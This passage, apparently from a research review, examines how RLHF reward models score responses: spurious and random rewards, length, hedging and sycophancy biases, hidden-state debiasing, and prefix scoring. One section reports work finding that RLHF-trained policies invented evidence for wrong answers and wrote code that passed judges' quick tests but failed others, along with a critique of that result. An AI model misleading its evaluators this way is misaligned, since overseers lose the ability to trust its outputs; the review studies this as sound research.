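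| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Most of these differences between the two rewards are small. When Yin and colleagues repeated another run with a new random seed, its MATH500 accuracy changed by 2 points. The clearest exception was OlympiadBench, where the verifier raised the 4B model's score from 38.7 to 41.3 percent and the reward model raised it only to 38.8. On MATH500, the share of the 4B model's answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent to 19.6 percent with the verifier and 20.8 percent with the reward model, so better formatting does not explain the gains.

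Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode aspects of correctness, but another of their runs weakens that explanation. They used the same reward model to train the 4B model on 5,000 chat prompts, only 4.4 percent of which concerned mathematics or statistics, and the trained model reached 79.2 percent on MATH500. The reward model scored very few mathematical answers in that run, so most of the gain did not depend on its distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. It may have rewarded habits that help across tasks, such as finishing a line of reasoning, or the training may have brought out abilities that the base model already had.

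Experiments with random rewards are an extreme case of the second possibility. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that even rewarding incorrect answers helped the Qwen model on this benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the largest shifts on MATH-500 and Minerva, another older benchmark. The gain on the newer LiveMathBench was marginal, and the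 same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Memorized test items are one possible cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes another, that random updates can reinforce useful behavior the starting model can already produce from the prompt. Yin and colleagues' experiment used different models, whose gains on AIME are harder to attribute to memorization because the 2026 exam is so recent. But none of the eight configurations in their main comparison used random rewards, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement required an informative score. It does show that optimizing this score did not reduce correctness. Best-of-N selection is a cleaner test because the policy stays fixed, so a random score cannot bring out hidden ability.

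### Removing the question

A score that tracks correctness should depend on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by deleting the question, replacing it with one from another problem, or changing its numbers at random. They also deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

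The four reward models Xu and colleagues used were trained on labels of correct and incorrect, not on preferences. Their scores estimate the probability of being correct, so they have a fixed zero point, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, and a change in a single score is meaningful. In the distributions of score changes they report, deleting the question generally moved the scores least, and leaving only the final answer moved them most. Among the edits to the question, changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

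The table shows how much the damage lowers accuracy in best-of-N selection. Accuracies are percentages averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, with eight candidates per problem from the Llama policy and 16 from the Qwen policy.

| Input to the reward model | Llama-3.2 1B, outcome reward model | Llama-3.2 1B, process reward model | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
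| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Question deleted | 32.2 | 31.1 | 66.1 |
| First half of solution deleted | 32.2 | 30.8 | 65.5 |
| Second half of solution deleted | 32.6 | 29.7 | 64.6 |
| Question from another problem | 24.0 | 23.2 | 65.4 |

With the Llama policy, selection kept 71 to 77 percent of its benefit without the question and lost all of it with the wrong question. The Qwen policy was already so accurate that selection added only about 2 points, too little to distinguish the conditions reliably. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and do not understand the problem.

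The results don't fully support that conclusion. Suppose the problem is to find what a shop takes in by selling 12 loaves at $3 and 5 cakes at $8. A typical solution reads: "12 loaves at $3 bring in $36, and 5 cakes at $8 bring in $40, so the total is $76." Someone who has never seen the question can work it out from this text and check the arithmetic. If a solution gives 12 times 3 as 34, the error is visible with or without the question. The question is needed only to catch a solution based on a misreading, such as one that starts from 13 loaves. Deleting the question therefore makes little difference if most wrong candidates contain errors that are visible without it.

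The other edits to the question had the effects expected of a score that tracks correctness. Changing the question from 12 loaves to 20 makes the old solution wrong, so its score should fall. Substituting a question from another problem makes every candidate wrong, so no ranking among them is meaningful and selection should do no better than chance, which is roughly what happened with the Llama policy. A solution with valid steps and starting facts that match the question is also correct, so "consistency" and correctness are nearly the same property on these problems.

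The results of cutting parts of the solution are harder to interpret. A reward model given only "$76" has to solve the problem itself to check the answer, and the input is also unlike its training data. Either could cause a large change in score. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model kept about three quarters of its benefit when the second half of the solution, including the final answer, was missing. It was ranking solutions by how they began, which looks more like predicting whether a solution will be correct than checking it.

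Two changes to the experiment would test Xu and colleagues' conclusion more directly. The first is to delete the question and also mask the facts that the solution restates. The second is to keep the question and compare the scores of two flawless solutions, one to that question and one to a slightly different problem. A score based only on internal coherence would be the same for both. The results so far come from models trained on correctness, and a model trained on preferences may rely on the question more or less than they do.

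### Actual and perceived quality

Annotators can reward only the quality they perceive, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn what looks right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared perceived and actual quality before and after training. The tasks were answering questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. For the stories, the reward came from one of two learned models, a general one trained on public chatbot comparisons or one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments. For the programs, the researchers imitated hurried human testers by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

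People then judged the responses, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training raised the share of story answers they approved by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 points with the specialized one. It raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 points, while correctness barely rose on either task. The judges' error rate on programs rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, and they approved 65.1 percent of wrong story answers after training with the specialized reward model, up from 41.0 percent before. The trained policies invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed others.

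Researchers often cited this as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of the story result to missing information. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the policy saw too little of the story to determine the answer. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

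Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model with a longer context window, and let the policy reason before answering. Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study, and they did not rerun the training with the specialized reward model or on the programming task, where the original code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. So their result overturns one of the three comparisons and casts doubt on the others. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

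In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended withholding the story from the reward model. They did so on purpose, they said, because real judges with limited time cannot check a long source against every answer. That is true of much annotation work, but it limits the finding to reward models that lack the source and so can score only how convincing an argument sounds. When a reward model trained on general preferences was given the story, it favored correct answers strongly enough to improve the policy by 23 points.

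## Testing for surface features by controlled edits

To test for surface features, the tester changes one feature of a response's appearance, keeps the content the same, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. The quality tests instead changed whether the response was right and kept its appearance fixed.

Suppose a tester takes the correct derivative "2x sin x + x² cos x" and adds two sentences that only restate the question. If the padded version scores 0.5 higher, the reward model predicts that 62 percent of labelers would choose it over the original. Padding may affect other responses differently, so the tester makes the same kind of edit to many responses and averages the score differences to get what statisticians call an average treatment effect.

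### Early findings on length

Scoring existing responses and checking whether the longer ones score higher is easier than making controlled edits, and early work on length relied heavily on such correlations. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated dialogue preferences (RLCD). Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. PPO training against the WebGPT reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the rise in score remained.

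They then replaced the learned score with a rule that rewarded answers close to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred policies trained on this rule to the starting model about as often as they preferred policies trained on the learned scores: 56 versus 58 percent on WebGPT, 59 versus 58 on Stack, and 64 versus 63 on RLCD. These simulated annotators may favor longer answers. But picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48, 57 and 52 percent of the time, in the same order, so training on the length rule must have changed more than length.

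Singhal and colleagues also removed training pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13 and held-out accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 percent, but the policy trained with the new reward model wrote much shorter answers and beat the standard policy 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

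### Why a correlation is not enough

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between response length and score in a standard reward model, although the preferred texts in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 against 707 tokens, counting the prompt). They conclude that the model had learned that longer is better. However, a model that scored thoroughness and ignored length could produce the same correlation if the longer test responses were more thorough.

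Pooling responses to different prompts can also distort the correlation between a feature and the score, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score can differ from prompt to prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts with five reward models. The mean absolute correlation between length and score was 0.32 when they pooled all the prompts and 0.10 within each prompt. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N sampling, which chooses among responses to the same prompt.

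### Rewriting a response twice

Editing thousands of responses by hand is slow, so testers usually ask a language model to do it, with an instruction such as "make this answer longer and change nothing else", but the model changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. A tester who compares a misspelled original with its longer rewrite will therefore mistake the effect of better spelling for an effect of length.

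Their remedy is to rewrite the response twice and leave the original out of the comparison. For a short original:

> short original → longer version → shortened again
>
> effect of length = score(longer version) − score(shortened again)

The language model has rewritten both compared texts, so both have clean spelling. If the original is long, the language model shortens it and then lengthens the result, and the tester again subtracts the shorter text's score from the longer one's.

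Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated vowel effect of −2, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more misleading as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

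The correction can matter just as much for length. The paper lists scores for eight randomly chosen forum answers that GPT-4o rewrote for length. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher when comparing each original with one rewrite, but 0.002 higher when comparing the two rewrites. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the full results show a similar gap. For several leading reward models of the time, comparing the average scores of long and short responses suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of how researchers measured it. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce the bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started penalizing complexity.

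Double rewriting depends on two assumptions. The language model must make the same incidental changes, on average, in both directions, and those changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the target feature is present. The first assumption may not hold for length, because a model has to add material to lengthen an answer and leave some out to shorten it, which may also change the content. The method also fails when a feature doesn't apply to the text. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Testers still have to read a sample of the rewrites. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also used GPT-4o rewrites and re-rewrites to study length and vagueness.

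### Length, hedging and agreement in five reward models

Fein and colleagues ran controlled tests on three reward models from the Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from 2023 built on the language model DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded each correct solution, to an average of 477 words, without changing the answer. A reward model that ignores length should rank the original and expanded correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often. The last two columns of the table give the results after a correction described below.

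| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect (%) | Verbose correct beats incorrect (%) | Concise, corrected (%) | Verbose, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

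The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7 percent on verbose solutions reflects their length or style rather than their correctness. The four newer models penalized verbosity and lost between 7.5 and 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers. Raw correlations would not have shown this reversal, because longer responses on RewardBench 2 tended to score higher under all five models, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61.

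In this design, only the verbose solution is a rewrite, a weakness that double rewriting was meant to fix. The 8-billion-parameter model may have introduced small mistakes or clumsy repetition as it expanded the text, and a reward model should penalize those. Rewriting the other two solutions at their original length would control for this.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also found that standard reward models for mathematics gave lower scores to longer solutions. Their evidence is weaker because they compared solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

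To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is 12" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12", using questions from four benchmarks. Some preference for the direct version is reasonable when the answer is right. But a reward model that can answer the question should still rank a hedged answer above a confident wrong one, whether the hedged answer is right or wrong. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually scored the confident one higher. On GSM8K, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7 percent of the time.

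To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so that they would not mistake uncertainty about the answer for sycophancy.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) |
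|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 |

Every figure in the middle column would be zero without the suggestion, so a single sentence from the user turned between about a quarter and two thirds of correct rankings into wrong ones. The two Llama-based models have the same number of parameters, but their figures differ by a factor of almost two, so size alone does not determine how sycophantic a reward model is.

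The order of the options also affected accuracy. The researchers moved the correct answer between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. On GSM8K questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the others. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was 15 points for DeBERTa and at most 5.3 for the others. The models also showed the bias when the options appeared as a list within a sentence, which is relevant because few users ask an assistant multiple-choice questions.

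The last test concerned the writing styles of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, Fein and colleagues measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this relative probability with the score. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest were for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose style correlated with higher scores under all five reward models (0.18 to 0.37). This test involved no edits, so it has the same problem as a raw correlation with length. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives relatively high probability to clear, well-organized text, a score that measured only quality would also correlate with its style.

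### Removing a feature from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the reward model's final hidden state that corresponds to each bias, and removed it.

They began with two groups of examples that differ in the feature, such as verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems. They averaged the hidden states h in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one:

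> p = (mean of h over verbose − mean of h over concise), scaled to length 1

The number p·h, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up, measures how far a hidden state extends in that direction. Null-space projection subtracts that part:

> h_new = h − α (p·h) p

With α at 1, nothing remains along p. If the head computes the score as w·h, where w is its list of weights, the new score is

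> w·h − α (p·h)(w·p)

The correction therefore changes scores only if the head gives some weight to the direction, which means that w·p is not zero.

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first number measures verbosity and the second correctness, and the head weights them −0.5 and 1. A concise correct solution with hidden state (1, 3) scores 2.5, an incorrect one with (1, 2) scores 1.5, and a verbose correct one with (4, 3) scores 1, which is lower than the incorrect solution's score. The difference between verbose and concise is (3, 0), so p is (1, 0). Removing p changes the scores to 3, 2 and 3, so both correct solutions now score higher than the incorrect one.

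The real models behaved similarly. For the AllenAI model, removing the length direction raised accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2 to 75.5 percent and left accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. The DeBERTa model ended up at roughly chance on both, since it had learned little about correctness. Removing the hedging direction reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero.

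The bias against hedging had also masked information about the reward model's reliability. Before the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a direct correct answer above its hedged version on nearly all MMLU questions, whether or not it could rank the unhedged answers correctly. Afterwards, it scored the direct answer higher on 65 percent of the questions it could rank correctly and 34 percent of those it could not, so the corrected score favored hedging mainly where the model was unreliable.

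Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In a related test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and measured how well the highest-scoring label tracked the reward model's own accuracy. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8B Qwen-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one.

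The correction for position worked well on DeBERTa, where it reduced the standard deviation on GSM8K from 27.7 to 4.3 points. In the newer models, it helped in some settings and made little difference in others.

Sycophancy was hard to correct by removing the direction that represents agreement. On questions from BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, removing it from the 8B Qwen-based Skywork model reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16 percent. But where the model had been wrong and the user was right, agreement also fell, from 57 to 16.8 percent. The direction represents agreement in general, so removing it also discards the useful evidence in a user's suggestion. For the AllenAI model on GSM8K, the correction increased agreement with wrong suggestions.

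Fein and colleagues group model style with sycophancy, arguing that style is too mixed with content for a linear correction to work. As further evidence, they trained a linear classifier to detect each feature in the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained another. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random example with the feature above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. For length in the AllenAI model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction carried nearly all the linear information. The two kinds of sycophancy, agreeing with right and with wrong suggestions, were hard to distinguish even before a direction was removed, with scores of 0.49 to 0.77. The evidence is less convincing for style, because its scores began at 0.66 to 0.85 and fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as they did for position.

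The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Removing the length direction lowered the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, it raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. Their bias against verbosity is large when an edit makes the correct solution almost three times as long, but it has little effect on a choice among ordinary samples. A policy trained on the corrected score might still exploit some other feature.

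### Planting a feature in the training data

Testing a trained reward model shows which features affect its score but not how it came to depend on them. To study how this dependence develops, researchers can add a meaningless feature to the training data and control how often it appears in preferred responses.

Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in a fixed share of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They then tested ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on unedited pairs, and again after adding the phrase to the rejected responses. These are the results with the phrase in 80 percent of training pairs:

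| How often the phrase was in the preferred response | Accuracy on unedited pairs (%) | Accuracy with the phrase on rejected responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3 | 90.7 |
| 50% | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| 70% | 86.4 | 79.7 |

The reward model learned to raise, lower or ignore the score for the phrase depending on what the phrase predicted. If the phrase appears in the preferred response 70 percent of the time and is unrelated to anything else, the weight that best fits the labels is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. A weight of that size reverses a ranking only when the rest of the text separates the two scores by less than 0.85, which fits a drop of about 7 points. A model that gives the phrase this weight is predicting its labels correctly, so the problem is in the data. When only 20 percent of pairs contained the phrase, the best-fitting weight was the same but the drop was about 2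 points, so the model seems to have learned the rarer feature less fully.

Even a much rarer feature can have a large effect if nothing else distinguishes the responses. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added pairs in which the two responses were identical except for formatting, with the formatted one marked as preferred. Roughly 500 pairs had bold text (0.7 percent of the training data) and roughly 1,000 had lists (1.4 percent). The resulting reward model scored the bold version higher 89 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without the added pairs, and the list version higher 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent. Because only the formatting differs within these pairs, training can reduce the loss on them only by changing how the model scores formatting. Developers might also be able to use a few hundred well-chosen pairs to teach a reward model to ignore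 a feature.

Yang and colleagues planted a stronger signal by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 percent of preferred responses and 20 percent of rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. If the two placements were independent, the preferred response was the one with the phrase in 16 of every 17 pairs where only one response had it. On test data where the phrase carried no information, the standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. Their own design lost only 1.7 points. It splits the hidden state into two parts, computes the score from one, and trains the other to contain no information about preferences. Yang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the base model to use the phrase, so the experiment does not distinguish between what the reward model learned from the comparisons and what the base model already contained.

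In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) set up training data so that the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers. As they weakened this correlation in the test data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47 percent, slightly below the 49 percent of a scorer that assigned random numbers. A version trained on representations from which they had tried to remove the phrase's influence never fell below 63 percent. The ordinary model was a small network on top of BERT, a language model from 2018, so larger reward models may lose less accuracy.

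### When length and format are part of quality

Length can be part of quality, as it was for summaries that covered more. Format can be too, since a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate.

Fein and colleagues deal with this by requiring only that length make no difference when correctness is fixed, and in particular that it not lift an incorrect answer above a correct one. The score need not otherwise be neutral about length. People can reasonably disagree about whether 171 or 477 words of working would serve a child better, but hardly anyone would choose a wrong answer because the right one was long. The reversals in their GSM8K test are therefore better evidence of a surface feature than a preference for one correct solution over another.

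*RewardExplainer* (2026), by contrast, counts a feature as a potential bias only if changing the feature in both directions affects the score as predicted and the reward model disagrees with human annotators about which response in the pair is better. This avoids flagging features that people value, but it also misses biases that the reward model has learned from annotators. If annotators choose responses with bold text without reading them, a reward model that favors bold text will agree with them, so the test won't count bold text as a bias.

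Many open-ended requests have no correct answer to hold fixed, so a tester could write three versions of a response: the original, one with added padding, and one with added useful information of the same length as the padding. The difference in score between the padded version and the original measures the effect of length, and the difference between the informative and padded versions measures the effect of content at equal length. To test for format, the tester could edit responses to different requests in the same way. A numbered list helps someone installing software but not someone who asked for a condolence letter. If numbering raises the score equally in both cases, the reward model is responding to the format whether or not it is useful.

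## Testing whether the score forecasts how an unfinished response will end

The edits described so far turned one finished response into another. A test of whether the score is a forecast needs a response that stops partway. The tester has a stated policy finish this prefix many times, scores every finished response and averages the results. If the reward model is a value function for that policy, its score for the prefix equals the average:

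> r(x, prefix) = average of r(x, y) over the policy's completions y of the prefix

Suppose an explanation of the derivative of x² sin x breaks off before its last line. The finished version scores 3 if the sign is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the policy gets the sign right 60 percent of the time, the unfinished explanation should score 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1, or 1.4. If the policy gets it right 95 percent of the time, it should score 2.8.

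Standard training doesn't use prefix scores, so they may not be on the same scale as final scores. Most studies therefore use a weaker test, checking whether the prefix with the higher score tends to become the better response. Failing this test counts against interpreting the score as a forecast, but passing is weaker evidence for that interpretation. Responses that start well usually end well, so a score that measured only the quality so far would also pass.

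### Scoring half a response

Nikulkov applied the weaker test to his seven standard Bradley-Terry reward models. Their accuracy was 83.9 to 93.5 percent on whole responses, but fell to between 48.0 and 60.1 percent when he read the score at the middle token. With roughly 8,000 held-out pairs, sampling error is about half a percentage point. Five of the models were therefore close to guessing, while the two largest, both at 60.1 percent, had learned something about how a response would end.

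These figures might be low only because first halves contain little information about which response is better. Ruling that out requires a model that does better on the same halves, and Nikulkov trained several such models.

### Training a reward model to forecast

His method, temporally coherent reward modeling, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms. Write rₖ for the score at token k and r_K for the score at the final token:

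> lookahead = Σ (rₖ − r_K)²
>
> smoothness = Σ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)²

In each bracket, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one.

The lookahead term turns the score into a forecast because of a basic property of squared error. If a prefix can end in several ways, with final scores z, then for any guess c

> average of (c − z)² = (c − average of z)² + variance of z

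The variance does not depend on c, so the best guess is the average. In the example, the endings worth 3 and −1 give the prefix a score of 1.4.

The smoothness term also makes the best score at each token the average final score, working backward one token at a time. At the second-to-last token, the best score is the average of the possible final scores. One token earlier, it is the average of those averages, which is again the average final score, and so on back to the start. This requires holding the later score fixed. Nikulkov shows that if training moved both scores in a bracket, each would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so the forecast would depend partly on the previous score.

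The two added terms match the two standard ways to train a value function in reinforcement learning. The lookahead term matches Monte Carlo learning, which fits the value at each point to the total reward that followed. In RLHF the only reward comes at the end, so that total is the final score. The smoothness term matches temporal difference learning, which fits each value to the next one. Unlike in standard value learning, the target is the reward model's own final score, so the model learns to forecast that score, including any bias toward length or formatting. The forecast also assumes an unusual policy, a mixture of whatever models or people wrote the training responses.

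The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

| Base model | Standard, whole response | Standard, first half | Retrained, whole response | Retrained, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 52.3 | 86.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 50.4 | 89.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 90.4 | 74.3 |
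| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 | 92.5 | 84.7 |

So first halves contain the information, and accuracy on whole responses hardly changed. But that accuracy is sensitive to how the terms are weighted. When Nikulkov used the lookahead term alone on the Llama model and raised its weight from 0.01 to 1, accuracy on whole responses fell from 92.7 to 72.8 percent.

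Retraining also made the token-by-token scores readable. One response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers had a 10 where the 8 should have been. The standard model's score jumped around throughout the response, while the retrained model's score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the correct numbers followed.

Nikulkov then checked whether the prefix scores equal the average final score, using the ending that each response actually had, and found that they do only approximately. The error shrank as the prefix grew, as it should. The scores were too low early in preferred responses and too high early in rejected ones. Even a perfect forecast would show that pattern, just as a good weather forecaster's average chance of rain, on days when it did rain, is below 100 percent. In the third check, high scores tended to rise further and low ones to fall further. This is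 the damaging result, because exact forecasts would leave the remaining change in the score unrelated to the current score. It means the model makes less use of the text than it could.

The title *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes the retrained models much better than the standard ones. The paper shows that the network behind a standard model, trained on the same comparisons, can forecast how a response will end if the loss trains it to do so. The paper's PPO experiments are consistent with this. A value function that started as a copy of the standard reward model needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. A retrained reward model served as the value function from the first step with no further training, and the resulting policies scored about as well on a separate reward model.

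### When early scores do predict final ones

Other researchers have found that ordinary reward models can pick out promising responses early. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) used this to speed up best-of-N sampling. Their program starts more responses than the computer's memory could hold if all of them were finished. Whenever memory runs low, it scores the unfinished responses, drops a fixed fraction of the lowest-scoring ones and continues with the rest. On one graphics processor, it reached scores that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to reach.

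The motivating example is a request for help with breaking into a bank account. A response that opened by refusing scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 partway through and −0.50 at the end. Across 1,000 responses to one prompt, the score after 256 tokens correlated substantially with the final score. The correlations were also positive across a sample of 100 prompts.

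Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, drew five responses to each instruction in a public dataset and found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the score of the full response. But some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores are necessarily identical. If these responses were otherwise typical, the correlation among the rest would be 0.75 if they made up a quarter of the sample and 0.62 if they made up half. The 0.81 figure also appears to pool all instructions, which can inflate it just as pooling prompts inflated the correlation between length and score.

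Correlations and pair accuracies look further apart than they are. If two scores jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

> ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.81 gives 80 percent, 0.5 gives 67 percent and 0.3 gives 60 percent. The results for Nikulkov's two largest standard models therefore roughly match a correlation of 0.3, and those for the smaller ones match a correlation near zero.

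Speculative rejection can work even when early scores are only modestly correlated with final scores. The best of 1,000 responses has a final score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, its early score is in the top half about 97 percent of the time, and with 0.3, about 85 percent. An early score can therefore be safe for discarding the bottom half of a large pool even if it poorly predicts which of two ordinary responses will finish better.

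Even so, two other papers found early scores unreliable. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) used an older 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the first third of responses to a single prompt, and found "barely any correlation" with the final scores. One prompt is weak evidence, but they also used a newer reward model to guide a tree search, which extends promising prefixes in several directions and abandons the others. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of ordinary best-of-128 between 50.5 and 53.0 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the early scores added little or nothing.

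Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut the preferred and rejected responses in a dialogue dataset to the same number of tokens. Reward models scored the fragment of the preferred response higher 57 percent of the time after five tokens and 60 percent after 50. Xie and colleagues treat anything below 100 percent as a defect, which is too strict, because even a perfect forecaster cannot know after five tokens how a response will end. The scores matched the quality of the fragment somewhat better than the outcome. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 which of the two fragments was better as it stood, the reward models agreed with those judgements more than 65 percent of the time at every length.

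### How each study scored a prefix

| Study | Prefix | Responses compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov | First half | Preferred and rejected, general dataset | 48 to 60% of pairs in the right order |
| Xie and colleagues | First 5 or 50 tokens | Preferred and rejected, dialogue dataset | 57% and 60% in the right order |
| Sun and colleagues | First 256 tokens | 1,000 from one policy, one prompt | Substantial correlation |
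| Wang and colleagues | First 100 tokens | Five from one policy for each of many prompts | Correlation of 0.81 |
| Qiu and colleagues | First third | Many from one policy, one prompt | Barely any correlation |

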